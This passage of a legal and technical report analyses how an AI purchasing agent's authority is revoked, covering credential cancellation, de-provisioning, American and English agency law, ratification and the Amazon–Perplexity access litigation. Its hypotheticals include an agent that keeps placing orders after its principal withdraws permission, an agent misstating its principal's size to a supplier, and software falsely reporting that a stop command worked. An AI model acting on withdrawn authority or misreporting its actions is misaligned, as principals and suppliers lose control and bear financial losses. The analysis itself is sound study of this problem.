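Liu, Yu and Jiang tried 39,991 combinations of withdrawals in randomly generated networks. In about 21% of the combinations, considering each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent.

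A cancellation can also miss agents if it relies on only one company's records. If D belongs to another company and depends entirely on the wholesaler's permission, a search of the wholesaler's system will find C but miss D. In tests on workflows from LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, searching only one company's records failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost authority. Cancelling everything downstream wrongly removed a shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another valid permission, while the VERA rule kept all 320 running.

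The researchers built these workflows for the study, so the results don't show how often companies share agents. The rule also treats any one valid permission as enough, which would be wrong where two people must both approve. It identifies which agents should lose authority but doesn't deliver the notices that would stop them.

The shop's permission lets the freight agent book deliveries for the shop, but the agent shouldn't use it to keep booking them for the wholesaler. Zhu and Wang therefore require a fresh authorisation before a shared agent continues an existing task, and this authorisation can't depend on the permission that has ended. Without it, the wholesaler's old bookings could go through under the shop's name.

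### Revoking a credential and retiring an agent

Cancelling a credential prevents one kind of access, but the agent may still have an account, a place on other companies' access lists, and saved instructions that start it again when somebody reconnects it. South distinguishes revocation, which ends current access, from *de-provisioning*, which permanently removes the agent's identity and everything it is entitled to do. In a company, an administrator would delete the agent's entry from the central identity system, which would notify the other systems to remove the agent from their access lists. Someone would also transfer or close whatever the agent owned.

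For the wholesaler, revocation would have stopped new orders once the last token expired. De-provisioning would also have stopped a new employee from reconnecting the old agent in March without knowing why someone had switched it off.

Deleting everything at once would destroy logs and memory that a court might need to establish what the agent did on Monday and Tuesday. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sets out a decommissioning procedure that begins with a written decision to withdraw the system and then preserves its outputs and decision logs. Later steps include checking the company's records for errors the system left, giving people a way to challenge its past decisions, and naming an officer responsible for what remains.

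Frimpong uses "accountability debris" for responsibilities that remain unresolved after a system stops. His strongest example is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-scoring system, which helped the authority wrongly accuse about 26,000 families. The authority had stopped using the system by 2021, but government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The comparison with AI agents is loose, because the system scored benefit claims and didn't place orders or sign contracts, but the case shows how much can remain to be settled.

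Nobody has yet tested the procedure. Frimpong concedes that companies have good reason not to follow it, because naming a responsible officer and documenting failures creates evidence that opponents can use against them. He expects companies to adopt it mainly if regulators or large customers require it and those that report honestly get some protection.

### How common unattended agents are

The figures on forgotten agents from Arrakis Security and the Cloud Security Alliance have limits besides their commercial backing. Arrakis studied only its own customers, and people answering the Alliance's survey could report only agents that someone had discovered.

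Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived credentials, but he doesn't name the survey or its sample. He also reports that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, which he attributes to OWASP, a non-profit software-security group. Kolhe leads the AI agent business at Okta, which sells identity software, and both figures cover software credentials in general. If the 47-day average is even roughly right, though, how long people take to cancel a credential matters far more than whether its tokens last five minutes or an hour.

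In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens against more than 700 organisations. The tokens connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to customers' other systems. Many were months old and still worked. The attack shows how long access can last but little about how well revocation works, because nobody had tried to cancel the tokens beforehand.

None of these sources measures how often an agent carries on after its principal tells it to stop, or for how long. A company could measure this by cancelling a test agent's permission and recording when each connected service first refuses it.

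### How the interval bears on negligence

The interval runs from the principal's decision to withdraw authority until the last connected service would refuse the agent. The longer it is, the more orders or other acts can follow, and different people control different parts of it. For the wholesaler, the largest part was the two days in which nobody cancelled the credential. If someone had cancelled it at 09:00, an hour-long access token would have expired by 10:00, and the agent could have placed no new orders after that, assuming the suppliers' systems checked the token's expiry. Only work already queued elsewhere could still have gone through.

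In a negligence claim, a court would compare the wholesaler's conduct with that of a reasonable business. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't authorise an agent without a way to revoke its permission, because courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent. They also argue that directors can't avoid responsibility by not knowing about agents that staff run without approval, since directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. Blycha and colleagues promote their own system for controlling agents, but a court could find a two-day delay unreasonable without accepting that system, because cancelling a token takes minutes.

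The deployer has a better defence for delays it couldn't shorten. If it cancelled the credential and told its suppliers within minutes, it could argue that a supplier's outdated cache or a broker's queue caused the rest of the delay. If its software falsely reported that a command had stopped, it could argue that it reasonably relied on the report, and a claimant might do better to pursue the developer. These defences weaken as the problem becomes better known. After the research of 2026, a company with a large purchasing agent would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a queued order going through after its token was cancelled.

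A supplier may still be able to hold the wholesaler to an order without proving carelessness, depending on what the supplier knew when it accepted the order. For either kind of claim, the parties would need records showing the order of events to the minute. Liu, Yu and Zhang kept the clocks on their 16 machines within ten milliseconds of one another, but the wholesaler, its suppliers and the agent's host would each have their own logs and clocks, and might have deleted the relevant entries before anyone asked for them.

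## Who is bound by what an agent does after revocation

The wholesaler might have to pay for goods its agent ordered after 09:00 on Monday, even if a court found that nobody had been careless. In American agency law, an agent's actual authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has withdrawn it. Apparent authority can last longer because it depends on what the supplier still has good reason to believe.

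### How an agent's authority ends

Section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lists the events that can end actual authority, including the death or dissolution of the principal or the agent, the principal's loss of mental capacity, an agreement between the two, a change of circumstances, and revocation.

Under § 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority, and an agent can resign, even if their contract promised a longer term. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If a firm mails a dismissal letter on Monday and its purchasing agent receives it on Wednesday, the agent still has actual authority on Tuesday. A principal usually can't revoke a power it gave as security, such as a lender's power to sell pledged shares if the borrower doesn't repay. A court might apply this exception to software that a lender uses to sell the shares.

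Actual authority can also end without any message from the principal. Under § 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for them. For example, a buyer whose job is to furnish a new shop should stop ordering shelves if the shop burns down.

Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority has no fixed duration and lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. A court considers each third party separately, so an agent may be able to bind its former principal to one supplier and not to another.

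Higgins gives an example in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*. An antiques collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a Sheraton table and writes to tell the auctioneers. Before the sale he finds a similar table for £50 and withdraws the instruction, but tells only the friend. The friend buys the first table anyway, for £40. The friend no longer had authority, but the collector must pay because nobody told the auctioneers.

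An English court applied this rule in *Summers v Solomon* (1857). The owner of a jeweller's shop had regularly paid for stock that his manager ordered from Summers. The manager left the job, ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because his earlier payments had shown Summers that the manager could order for him, and nobody had told Summers that this had changed.

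In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. The husband later became insane, and she ordered boots and shoes while he was in an asylum. After he recovered, the tradesman sued him for the price and won. Higgins shows that the three appeal judges disagreed about whether insanity had ended the wife's authority. Lord Justice Brett thought it had, Lord Justice Bramwell thought that only a more severe condition would have, and Lord Justice Cotton saw no need to decide. All three held the husband liable. Brett reasoned that when two innocent people suffer because of somebody else's act, the loss should fall on the one whose representation started the trouble. The wholesaler's equivalent representation would be its two years of paying for what its agent ordered.

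Barnes and Oldham, in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, trace the reason for protecting outsiders to judges in the age of slow post, when a merchant might trade through a broker he seldom saw. In *Pickering v Busk* (1812), a merchant in Hull bought hemp and had it put in the name of his London agent, who sold it. Lord Ellenborough upheld the sale because strangers can judge only by what the parties do, not by private messages between principal and broker.

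Many lawyers explain apparent authority as a form of estoppel, but Barnes and Oldham find little historical support for this. They think the doctrine came from judges who read a principal's conduct as a reasonable outsider would, as courts now read contracts. The disagreement can affect how much a supplier recovers. Suppose Supplier A accepts the order for $40,000 of kettles and hears of the withdrawal before packing any. If apparent authority is a form of estoppel, A may have no claim, because it hasn't yet lost anything by believing the agent. But § 2.03 of the Restatement doesn't require a loss, so an American court could hold that the contract already existed and award A its lost profit.

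### Notice when the agent is software

Revocation under § 3.10 takes effect when the agent has notice, and only a person can have legal notice. Read literally, the rule would make it impossible to revoke an AI agent's authority. Under the tool view, this problem does not arise because the software never had authority.

A court that applied § 3.10 by analogy would have to decide when the software counted as informed. The wholesaler's manager might have made the decision at 09:00 and told only her colleagues. She might have emailed the agent, and the message might have waited in its inbox until the next run on Tuesday. Or she might have edited the saved instructions, so that the model would receive the change the next time it started.

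The best substitute for notice is probably a change that will affect the agent's next run, such as a new instruction, a cancelled schedule or a cancelled credential. Logs can show when somebody made the change, and under this test a deployer couldn't end the agent's authority just by deciding to in a meeting. Whether an email to the agent would count is less certain. A human buyer has notice once she has read a dismissal letter, even if she keeps ordering. By analogy, an AI agent would have notice once the model had processed the email, even if the agent then ignored it.

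If the manager told only her colleagues, the agent would have kept its actual authority through Monday and Tuesday, and all three orders would have been authorised, even Supplier C's. C could point out that the Restatement's sections on a principal's death and loss of capacity contain a sentence ending the agent's authority as against any third party who has notice, and that § 3.10 does not. The wholesaler's best reply is that, under contract law, a seller who has notice that a customer wants no more orders can't reasonably treat the next one as a genuine offer.

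In practice, it may matter little when actual authority ended. Higgins argues that an agent's authority matters only between the principal and the agent, for example when the principal wants the agent to repay a loss. An outsider's claim depends on whether the agent still had the power to bind the principal. The wholesaler can't recover money from its software, so a court could leave the question about notice open and ask what each supplier had reason to believe. Blycha and colleagues take the same approach to AI agents, citing § 3.11 and *Drew v Nunn*. They think a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to people who deal with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

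### Supplier A: long dealings and no warning

Supplier A has the strongest claim because the wholesaler had paid for the agent's orders for two years and nobody told A that anything had changed. Paying for earlier orders is the kind of conduct that bound the shop owner in *Summers v Solomon*.

The wholesaler's best argument is that if the agent normally bought $4,000 of goods at a time, a sudden order for $40,000 should have prompted A to call. Mik objects that outsiders may not see the software as a separate representative, but this wouldn't change the result.

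The tool view leads to the same result more directly, because A had no reason to doubt an ordinary-looking order from the wholesaler's own machine. So the wholesaler owes A $40,000 unless the order was clearly unusual for the wholesaler.

### Supplier B: a newcomer with a public listing

Supplier B can argue under § 2.03 that the wholesaler was presenting the agent as authorised when B first dealt with it, because the wholesaler's website still listed the agent at the time. B doesn't need to rely on lingering authority under § 3.11, which fits B's case poorly. That section concerns a belief that the agent *continues* to have authority, and B had no earlier dealings with the agent from which such a belief could continue.

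B must show that its belief came from the wholesaler. That's easy if somebody at B read the listing before accepting the order. Otherwise, B has to rely on the credential. A credential the wholesaler issued is good evidence, but one the agent obtained from another company proves much less.

The wholesaler would add that a careful supplier checks before shipping $15,000 of goods to a new customer, and that one phone call would have revealed the withdrawal. That is a fair point, but taking down a web page is also easy, and one correction would have protected every supplier that looked, even though the wholesaler couldn't be expected to write to suppliers it had never dealt with. The English Partnership Act 1890 divides the burden in a similar way. People who have dealt with a firm can treat a departed partner as still belonging to it until they have notice of the change, while an announcement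 in the *London Gazette* counts as notice to those who have never dealt with the firm.

If B can't establish apparent authority, it could argue estoppel under § 2.05, since the wholesaler carelessly left the listing up. B would have to show that it changed its position, for instance by shipping the goods. On the tool view, the listing hardly matters because the wholesaler's own software placed the order. B probably recovers its $15,000, though its claim is less certain than A's claim to $40,000.

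### Supplier C: a notice that nobody read

The notice reached Supplier C before the order did, but C's system relied on a stored copy of an earlier check. The wholesaler would argue that C can't improve its position by ignoring its own messages. Under § 1.04 of the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or have received an effective notification of it.

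Two American statutes support the wholesaler. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic message counts as received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. The Act covers only whether C received the message, and other law determines the legal effect. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most American sales of goods, a notice to an organisation takes effect for a transaction when it reaches the individual handling that transaction, or when it would have reached that individual if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on important information and reasonably following them. No individual handled C's order, so a court would probably focus on C's routines.

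C's better argument is not that nobody read the notice but that the wholesaler never cancelled the credential, so C's system would have found it valid even if it had checked again that minute. The wholesaler had therefore sent notice that the agent had lost its authority while leaving it a working credential that suggested the opposite. C might also argue that the wholesaler could have solved the problem by cancelling the credential, but chose to rely on its suppliers instead.

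This argument isn't strong enough if the notice was clear. A supplier that gets a letter saying a buyer has been dismissed can't keep serving him just because he still has his company card. C could still have a good case if the notice arrived at 09:01 and the order at 09:02, because even a well-run system might not have applied the notice by then. But if the order came on Tuesday afternoon, C had a day to act on a message that its own software had stored. C would also have a good case if the wholesaler sent the notice to an address that C didn't use for such messages.

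C probably also loses on the tool view, since it had reason to know that the wholesaler didn't want the order. But the wholesaler, rather than C, would have the burden of proof, so deleted logs at either company could decide the case.

| Order | Agency view | Tool view | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $40,000 | Wholesaler pays | Wholesaler pays | An order far larger than usual |
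| B, $15,000 | Wholesaler probably pays | Wholesaler pays | B never saw the listing, and the wholesaler didn't issue the credential (agency view only) |
| C, $25,000 | C probably bears the loss | C probably bears the loss, if the wholesaler can prove that C ought to have known | The notice came moments before the order, or went to the wrong address |

On the most likely facts, the wholesaler owes $55,000 of the $80,000, and C can't enforce its order for the other $25,000. If the wholesaler keeps the goods, though, that may count as accepting the order.

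### The claim C would have had against a human buyer

If a dismissed human buyer had placed the order with C, C could have sued the buyer. The rule comes from *Collen v Wright* (1857), in which a land agent honestly but wrongly believed he could grant a long lease of a farm. The would-be tenant couldn't enforce the lease against the owner, but recovered his losses from the agent's estate. Higgins quotes the principle that anyone who contracts as an agent promises, at least by implication, that the authority "does in point of fact exist", a promise known as the implied warranty of authority.

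An agent can break the warranty without being careless. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors accepted the court papers and filed a defence for a client in a defamation case, not knowing that he had become insane before it began. The Court of Appeal held that their authority had already ended and ordered them to pay the other side's wasted costs. Under the Restatement's more lenient rule, a principal's incapacity doesn't end an agent's authority until the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has declared it.

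Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, the agent owes the third party the benefit that party expected from the contract. If C had to resell its $25,000 of goods for $18,000, a human buyer would owe it the $7,000 difference. The agent isn't liable if the principal is bound, so Suppliers A and B wouldn't need the warranty. A third party also can't claim if it *knew* that the agent had no authority. C had received a notice, but nobody had read it, so C arguably didn't know. C might therefore have recovered from a human buyer even though it couldn't recover from the wholesaler.

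An AI agent has no money and can't make a promise. The obvious substitutes don't work well either. The developer never claimed to be buying kettles for the wholesaler, and the host only ran the program. An employee who had set up the agent without permission might count as the person who claimed to have authority, but the wholesaler's staff had set it up properly. C could try a negligence claim against the wholesaler, but courts are reluctant to compensate for purely financial loss, and C failed to act on the notice.

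How much C has lost in practice depends on which human agent the software is compared with. A dismissed purchasing clerk rarely has $25,000, whereas solicitors and professional brokers carry insurance. A human buyer who knows the warranty makes her personally liable also has a reason to stop when she hears a rumour of her dismissal, whereas software has no such reason.

Suppliers can fill the gap by contract. C's terms could make each customer responsible for every order that carries its credential until, say, an hour after C acknowledges a cancellation. C would then have a solvent defendant for orders placed during that hour, and customers would have a clear deadline. This can't help a supplier like B, which has no contract before the first order arrives.

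### Whether checkable credentials reduce the problem

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so that an agent carries one token identifying its user, one identifying the agent, and one stating what the user allows it to do. A supplier could check the tokens' signatures automatically. They argue that third parties would then rely less on appearances, which would reduce both the need for apparent authority and the risk of blaming the wrong person.

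This is convincing for disputes about whether a principal ever gave permission, or how much it gave. If the wholesaler had signed a $10,000 limit per order, all three suppliers' systems could have rejected the disputed orders.

It's much less convincing after a withdrawal. Nobody had cancelled the wholesaler's credential, so every check on Tuesday would have succeeded. A supplier that had verified the wholesaler's own signature would have an even better reason to believe in the agent's authority than the jeweller's supplier had in 1857. While a credential stays valid, checking it tends to strengthen apparent authority. A supplier that could have checked but didn't would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. South and colleagues also acknowledge that a service can skip the full login procedure and accept the delegation token directly, though it is then less sure that the token is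 still current. The busy suppliers that most need up-to-date information would be tempted to take that shortcut.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which each company has a checkpoint that evaluates an agent's permission before every act. When a principal revokes an agent, the system sends the revocation to the checkpoints of the companies it deals with and then records it in a registry. A checkpoint that hasn't received the revocation stops accepting the agent's credential when that credential expires, so the expiry time limits how long the principal remains exposed. A contract between the companies could provide that a revocation sent this way counts as notice from the time the registry records it.

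Such a clause would decide C's case by the recorded time, which C would have agreed to in advance, so there would be no need to argue about caches and unread messages. But it could be unfair. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang, a server acknowledged cancellation notices that never reached the gateways behind it. A supplier whose connection failed in that way would bear the loss from a notice its checkpoint never received. A fairer clause would count time from when the supplier's system acknowledges the notice and leave the supplier responsible for delays on its own side.

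Blycha and colleagues would also let companies agree on a period for fixing problems before a revocation takes effect. This makes sense where stopping an agent suddenly would cause serious loss, but the principal presumably remains bound until then.

Blycha and colleagues concede that the effect of a recorded revocation on outsiders depends on legislation. This matters for Supplier B, which had no contract with the wholesaler before the agent approached it. A law could treat the registry like the *London Gazette* and bind newcomers to what it records. That would be reasonable once checking the registry was quick, free and common, but until then it would shift losses onto small suppliers that had never heard of it.

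### When a website refuses the agent

Sometimes the other party objects to an agent that its principal still wants to use. An agent that shops on a website needs its user's authority to buy and the website's permission to enter, and either can end while the other continues.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a company that accessed Facebook through accounts whose owners had shared their passwords with it. According to Mondaq, the court held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access despite the users' consent. By continuing after a cease-and-desist letter, the company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

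Amazon tried to apply this to Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf dated 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's store and told it to stop. Amazon sued in November, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on the ground that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, but temporary stays kept the order from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

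The Ninth Circuit reversed her on 4 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the way the assistant works decided the appeal. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user was the one entering Amazon's store, with the assistant as an aid. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly.

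The court also relied on the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally gains access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court took "whoever" to mean a person, which the assistant isn't, "however advanced". Treating the chatbot as a tool made its deployer liable in *Moffatt*, but here the same view protected the company that supplied the software, because its customer was the one using the tool.

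In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that the decision is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and it observed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to examine the software supplier's conduct more closely, which he thinks will make cases expensive and their results inconsistent.

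The wholesaler's agent would probably be treated differently, because it runs on a host's servers and contacts suppliers' systems directly, as the systems in *Power Ventures* did. If Supplier A told the wholesaler and the host to keep the agent out and it kept ordering, the host couldn't easily argue that only the wholesaler's own computer had entered A's system. But the Ninth Circuit hasn't decided such a case for an AI agent, and the wholesaler would still be the one that wanted the goods.

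Amazon has since moved towards contract law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. If the accusation concerns how the assistant reaches Amazon's store, it could reopen the question that decided the appeal. The case is back in the district court, which hasn't ruled on whether Perplexity is liable.

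Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that shoppers saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta said at launch that Muse can use what people put in its secure storage without seeing their passwords or payment methods.

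A refusal like this doesn't revoke the authority the user gave the agent. If a shopper asks Muse to buy a kettle and Amazon accepts the order despite having objected to the software, the shopper can't use that objection to disown the order. The shopper does risk losing the account or facing a claim for breaking the website's terms.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues for a right of account holders to have software use their accounts for them, within the account's existing permissions, as long as they can revoke the delegation. If platforms could refuse any agent, they could wait until users and agent companies had invested in making one work, then demand payment or shut it out. An unconditional right for users, however, could impose security and privacy risks on everyone else. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification, under which a platform could refuse an agent that failed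 the standard but couldn't refuse a certified one merely because it was software.

The evidence for this is an economic model and simulations with illustrative values, so it shows that certification could be better, but not that it would be for Amazon. The proposal would help with withdrawn agents because one that ignored its user's revocation would fall outside the protected right, and the platform could block it even if the user had forgotten to tell anyone.

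### What would settle who bears C's loss

The unresolved question is how long a supplier may rely on a live credential after a notice of revocation reaches its computers. A court could answer it in a case like C's if both companies had kept their logs. The most useful ruling would state whether the time starts at receipt or after a reasonable processing period, and whether the principal's failure to cancel the credential extends that time.

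Legislatures could settle the matter sooner by amending the electronic-transactions statutes, which already define when a message is received but not when an automated system must act on it. Trade associations could set a deadline for their members in standard supply terms. To choose a sensible deadline, both would need to know how long ordinary ordering systems take to start refusing an agent's orders after acknowledging its revocation. A supplier that accepted an order the next day would have little excuse if most systems take a few seconds, but if most take a day, courts would have to decide whether common practice is good enough.

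## Whether a principal can accept unauthorised acts afterwards, or by silence

Even if an order didn't bind the wholesaler when the agent placed it, the wholesaler's later conduct can. If the wholesaler learns of the order and approves it, the law treats the agent as having had authority from the start. This is called ratification, and it doesn't require a signature. A principal can ratify by paying an invoice, keeping the goods or, occasionally, saying nothing, so a deployer whose agent has been ordering for days may ratify some of the orders without meaning to.

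### What ratification requires

Under § 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, people ratify an act by showing that they agree to be bound by it, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that they agree. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that American, English and French law don't require the principal to tell anyone, while German and South African law require the principal to tell either the agent or the third party. An internal email from the wholesaler's manager approving Supplier B's order might therefore be enough to ratify the order in an American court, if B obtained the email during a lawsuit.

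If the agent places an order on Tuesday and the manager approves it on Friday, the contract dates from Tuesday. Ratification also covers how the agent won the deal. If the agent got credit from B by saying that the wholesaler had forty shops when it has four, then by ratifying the order the wholesaler also becomes answerable for the false statement.

Silence alone usually doesn't ratify an unauthorised act. DeMott thinks a principal who knows all the facts and does nothing hasn't shown consent. But a court may infer consent if past dealings would lead the third party to take silence as approval, or if the principal keeps what the unauthorised act produced. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (Justia), quotes a 1972 case in which the court looked for conduct "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" except approval.

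In *Meeks v. Adams Louisiana Co.*, a 1943 case in Open Casebook, a husband forged his wife's signature on an oil lease covering three parcels of farmland. She said she wanted nothing to do with the lease, but did little about it for several years and later used the land, including any oil royalties, as security for a loan. The court still released from the lease the parcel that had always been hers.

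Under § 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. In the casebook's example, a shop owner tells her decorator never to spend more than $200 on one item, but he agrees to pay $500 for a velvet painting. The seller phones to arrange delivery without mentioning the price, and the owner agrees a time. She hasn't ratified the purchase, because she didn't know the price. Under Section 2314 of the California Civil Code, a principal can also rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

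Section 4.07 bars a principal from ratifying only part of a single transaction. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Adv. Co*, an employee ordered advertising illustrations in his firm's name without authority. The supplier wrote to thank the firm for its custom, and the firm went on using the illustrations. The firm later said the employee had misdescribed the terms. The court held it to the whole contract, because the firm knew from the letter that some contract existed and could have asked about the terms.

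Under § 4.04, a principal can ratify only if it existed when the agent acted, so a company can't ratify a contract made for it before it existed. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), the promoters of a planned hotel company bought wine on its behalf. The company was formed and took the wine, but collapsed without paying, and the court held the promoters personally liable. A founder whose AI agent rents equipment in the name of a company she will register next week runs the same risk. Once the company exists, it can agree to take over the contract, but the founder stays liable unless the supplier releases her.

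### Whether the supplier can back out first

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. The principal can watch the market and approve the deal only if it has become a good one, while the third party, thinking it already has a contract, passes up other buyers.

English law gave principals a particularly strong option to ratify in *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889). Lambert offered to buy a company's sugar works, and the managing director accepted without authority. Lambert withdrew his offer before the company ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal still held him to the contract, because the ratification took effect from the date of the acceptance, which was before he withdrew.

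Later judges narrowed the rule. In 1890 a court held that a hospital board couldn't ratify a contract for eggs after deliveries were due to begin. In *Fleming v Bank of New Zealand* (1900), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, reserved the right to reconsider *Bolton*. In *Watson v Davies* (1931), an English judge let a seller withdraw because the people who accepted his offer had told him their board still had to approve it.

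American law mostly rejects *Bolton*. Under § 4.05, a third party can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies, apparently even if it knew that the agent had no authority. The principal also can't ratify after a material change that would make it unfair to bind the third party, or after a deadline that fixes the third party's rights. In the casebook's example, a buyer can't ratify a corn purchase after the price has moved sharply. According to the old treatise in Chest of Books' *Effect Of Ratification Adversary Party*, Wisconsin's courts once went further and required the third party to agree again after the principal had ratified.

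In Germany, the third party can demand that the principal decide whether to accept the act, and if the principal doesn't reply within two weeks, the silence counts as a refusal. Dutch law has a similar procedure but allows a reasonable period instead of a fixed one.

### Orders that don't name the deployer

In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), Roberts, a corn merchant, had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and Keighley, Maxsted, up to a certain price. He bought from Durant at a higher price and in his own name, though he privately intended the purchase to be joint. Keighley, Maxsted agreed the next day to share the wheat, but then refused to take it. Durant sued, and the House of Lords found for Keighley, Maxsted, holding that the firm couldn't ratify the purchase because Roberts had never told Durant he was buying for anyone else.

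Under the Restatement (Third), by contrast, an undisclosed principal can ratify what its agent did. But § 4.03 requires that the actor acted as an agent or claimed to be one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a man sued three payday lenders and two marketing companies over an unlawful advertising text. AC Referral, which sent the text and would have earned a fee on any resulting loan, had a contract with only one of the five, Click Media, and had never heard of the others. The court held that the other four couldn't have ratified the text.

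An AI agent that signs its orders with the wholesaler's name clearly claims to act for the wholesaler. The position is doubtful if the agent buys through its own marketplace account or digital wallet, without naming anybody, after its principal has withdrawn permission. An English court following *Keighley* would hold that the principal could not ratify the purchase. An American court would have to decide whether the agent was still acting as an agent after permission was withdrawn.

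### Ratifying what software did

Ratification is also hard to apply to an AI agent because it adopts an act done by somebody else. The case in California's instruction refers to an act by "another person", and software isn't a person. The Ninth Circuit reached that conclusion about Perplexity's shopping assistant in August 2026. It was interpreting the federal hacking statute, not the law of ratification, but a deployer's lawyers would certainly cite the ruling.

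On the tool view, the order was the wholesaler's own message. If the supplier had no reason to doubt it, there was a contract from the start and nothing to ratify. If the supplier ought to have known that the wholesaler didn't want the goods, as Supplier C probably should have, there was no contract. But the supplier makes a new offer by shipping the goods, which the wholesaler can accept by treating them as its own.

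Suppose C's $25,000 of goods arrive on Wednesday. On Thursday C asks for them back because another customer will pay $30,000, and on Friday the wholesaler replies that it's keeping them. C withdrew in time if it made a new offer, and also under the American rules on ratification. The wholesaler could hold C to Tuesday's price only under *Bolton*, so the choice between ratification and a new offer affects withdrawal mainly in England.

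The choice between ratification and acceptance of an offer could matter everywhere when the deployer didn't know the relevant facts. Ratification requires that knowledge, whereas courts judge acceptance by how the conduct looks to the other side. A wholesaler that sold the goods without realising where they came from might have accepted an offer without ratifying anything.

Lawyers who write about AI agents mostly assume that ratification applies. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects it to bind a business that knowingly accepts the benefits of its agent's unauthorised act. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, from April 2026, warns that leaving an act unchallenged can also bind a company, and adds that American courts had yet to rule definitively. None appears to have done so since.

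Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, would prefer courts to rely less on ratification, because nobody knows whether a purchase is binding until the principal decides whether to ratify it. She would ask instead whether the purchase fell within the principal's authorised objective and commercially sensible limits. That would give suppliers an earlier answer, but it doesn't help when an agent's authority has been withdrawn, because the agent may keep buying the sort of thing it was originally told to buy.

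### Unread logs and deliberate ignorance

To ratify an act, a principal must actually know the material facts, or go ahead despite being aware that it doesn't know them. A company can hold a complete record of its agent's orders that nobody there has read, so an unread log entry is not knowledge in itself. For a notice of revocation, by contrast, reason to know can be enough, which is why Supplier C's unread message counted against it. DeMott, in her 2026 article on agentic AI, raises the possibility that a court might treat everything the software had processed as the deployer's knowledge. The knowledge requirement would then always be met, because the agent's records always include what it ordered.

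Jury instructions differ in how readily they let jurors find that the defendant knew the facts. Under the UNC School of Government's *Agency*, a North Carolina instruction, the defendant has no duty to investigate, but jurors can find that it knew the facts if a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked them out. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal trials, is stricter. It requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events.

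A principal takes the risk of what it doesn't know if it knows something that would make a reasonable person investigate, but ratifies without doing so. In the Restatement's example, a buyer who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building approves the purchase without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In *Kristensen*, by contrast, Click Media knew only that AC Referral might advertise by text, which was ordinary marketing. The Ninth Circuit found that this gave Click Media no reason to investigate and held that it hadn't ratified the unlawful texts.

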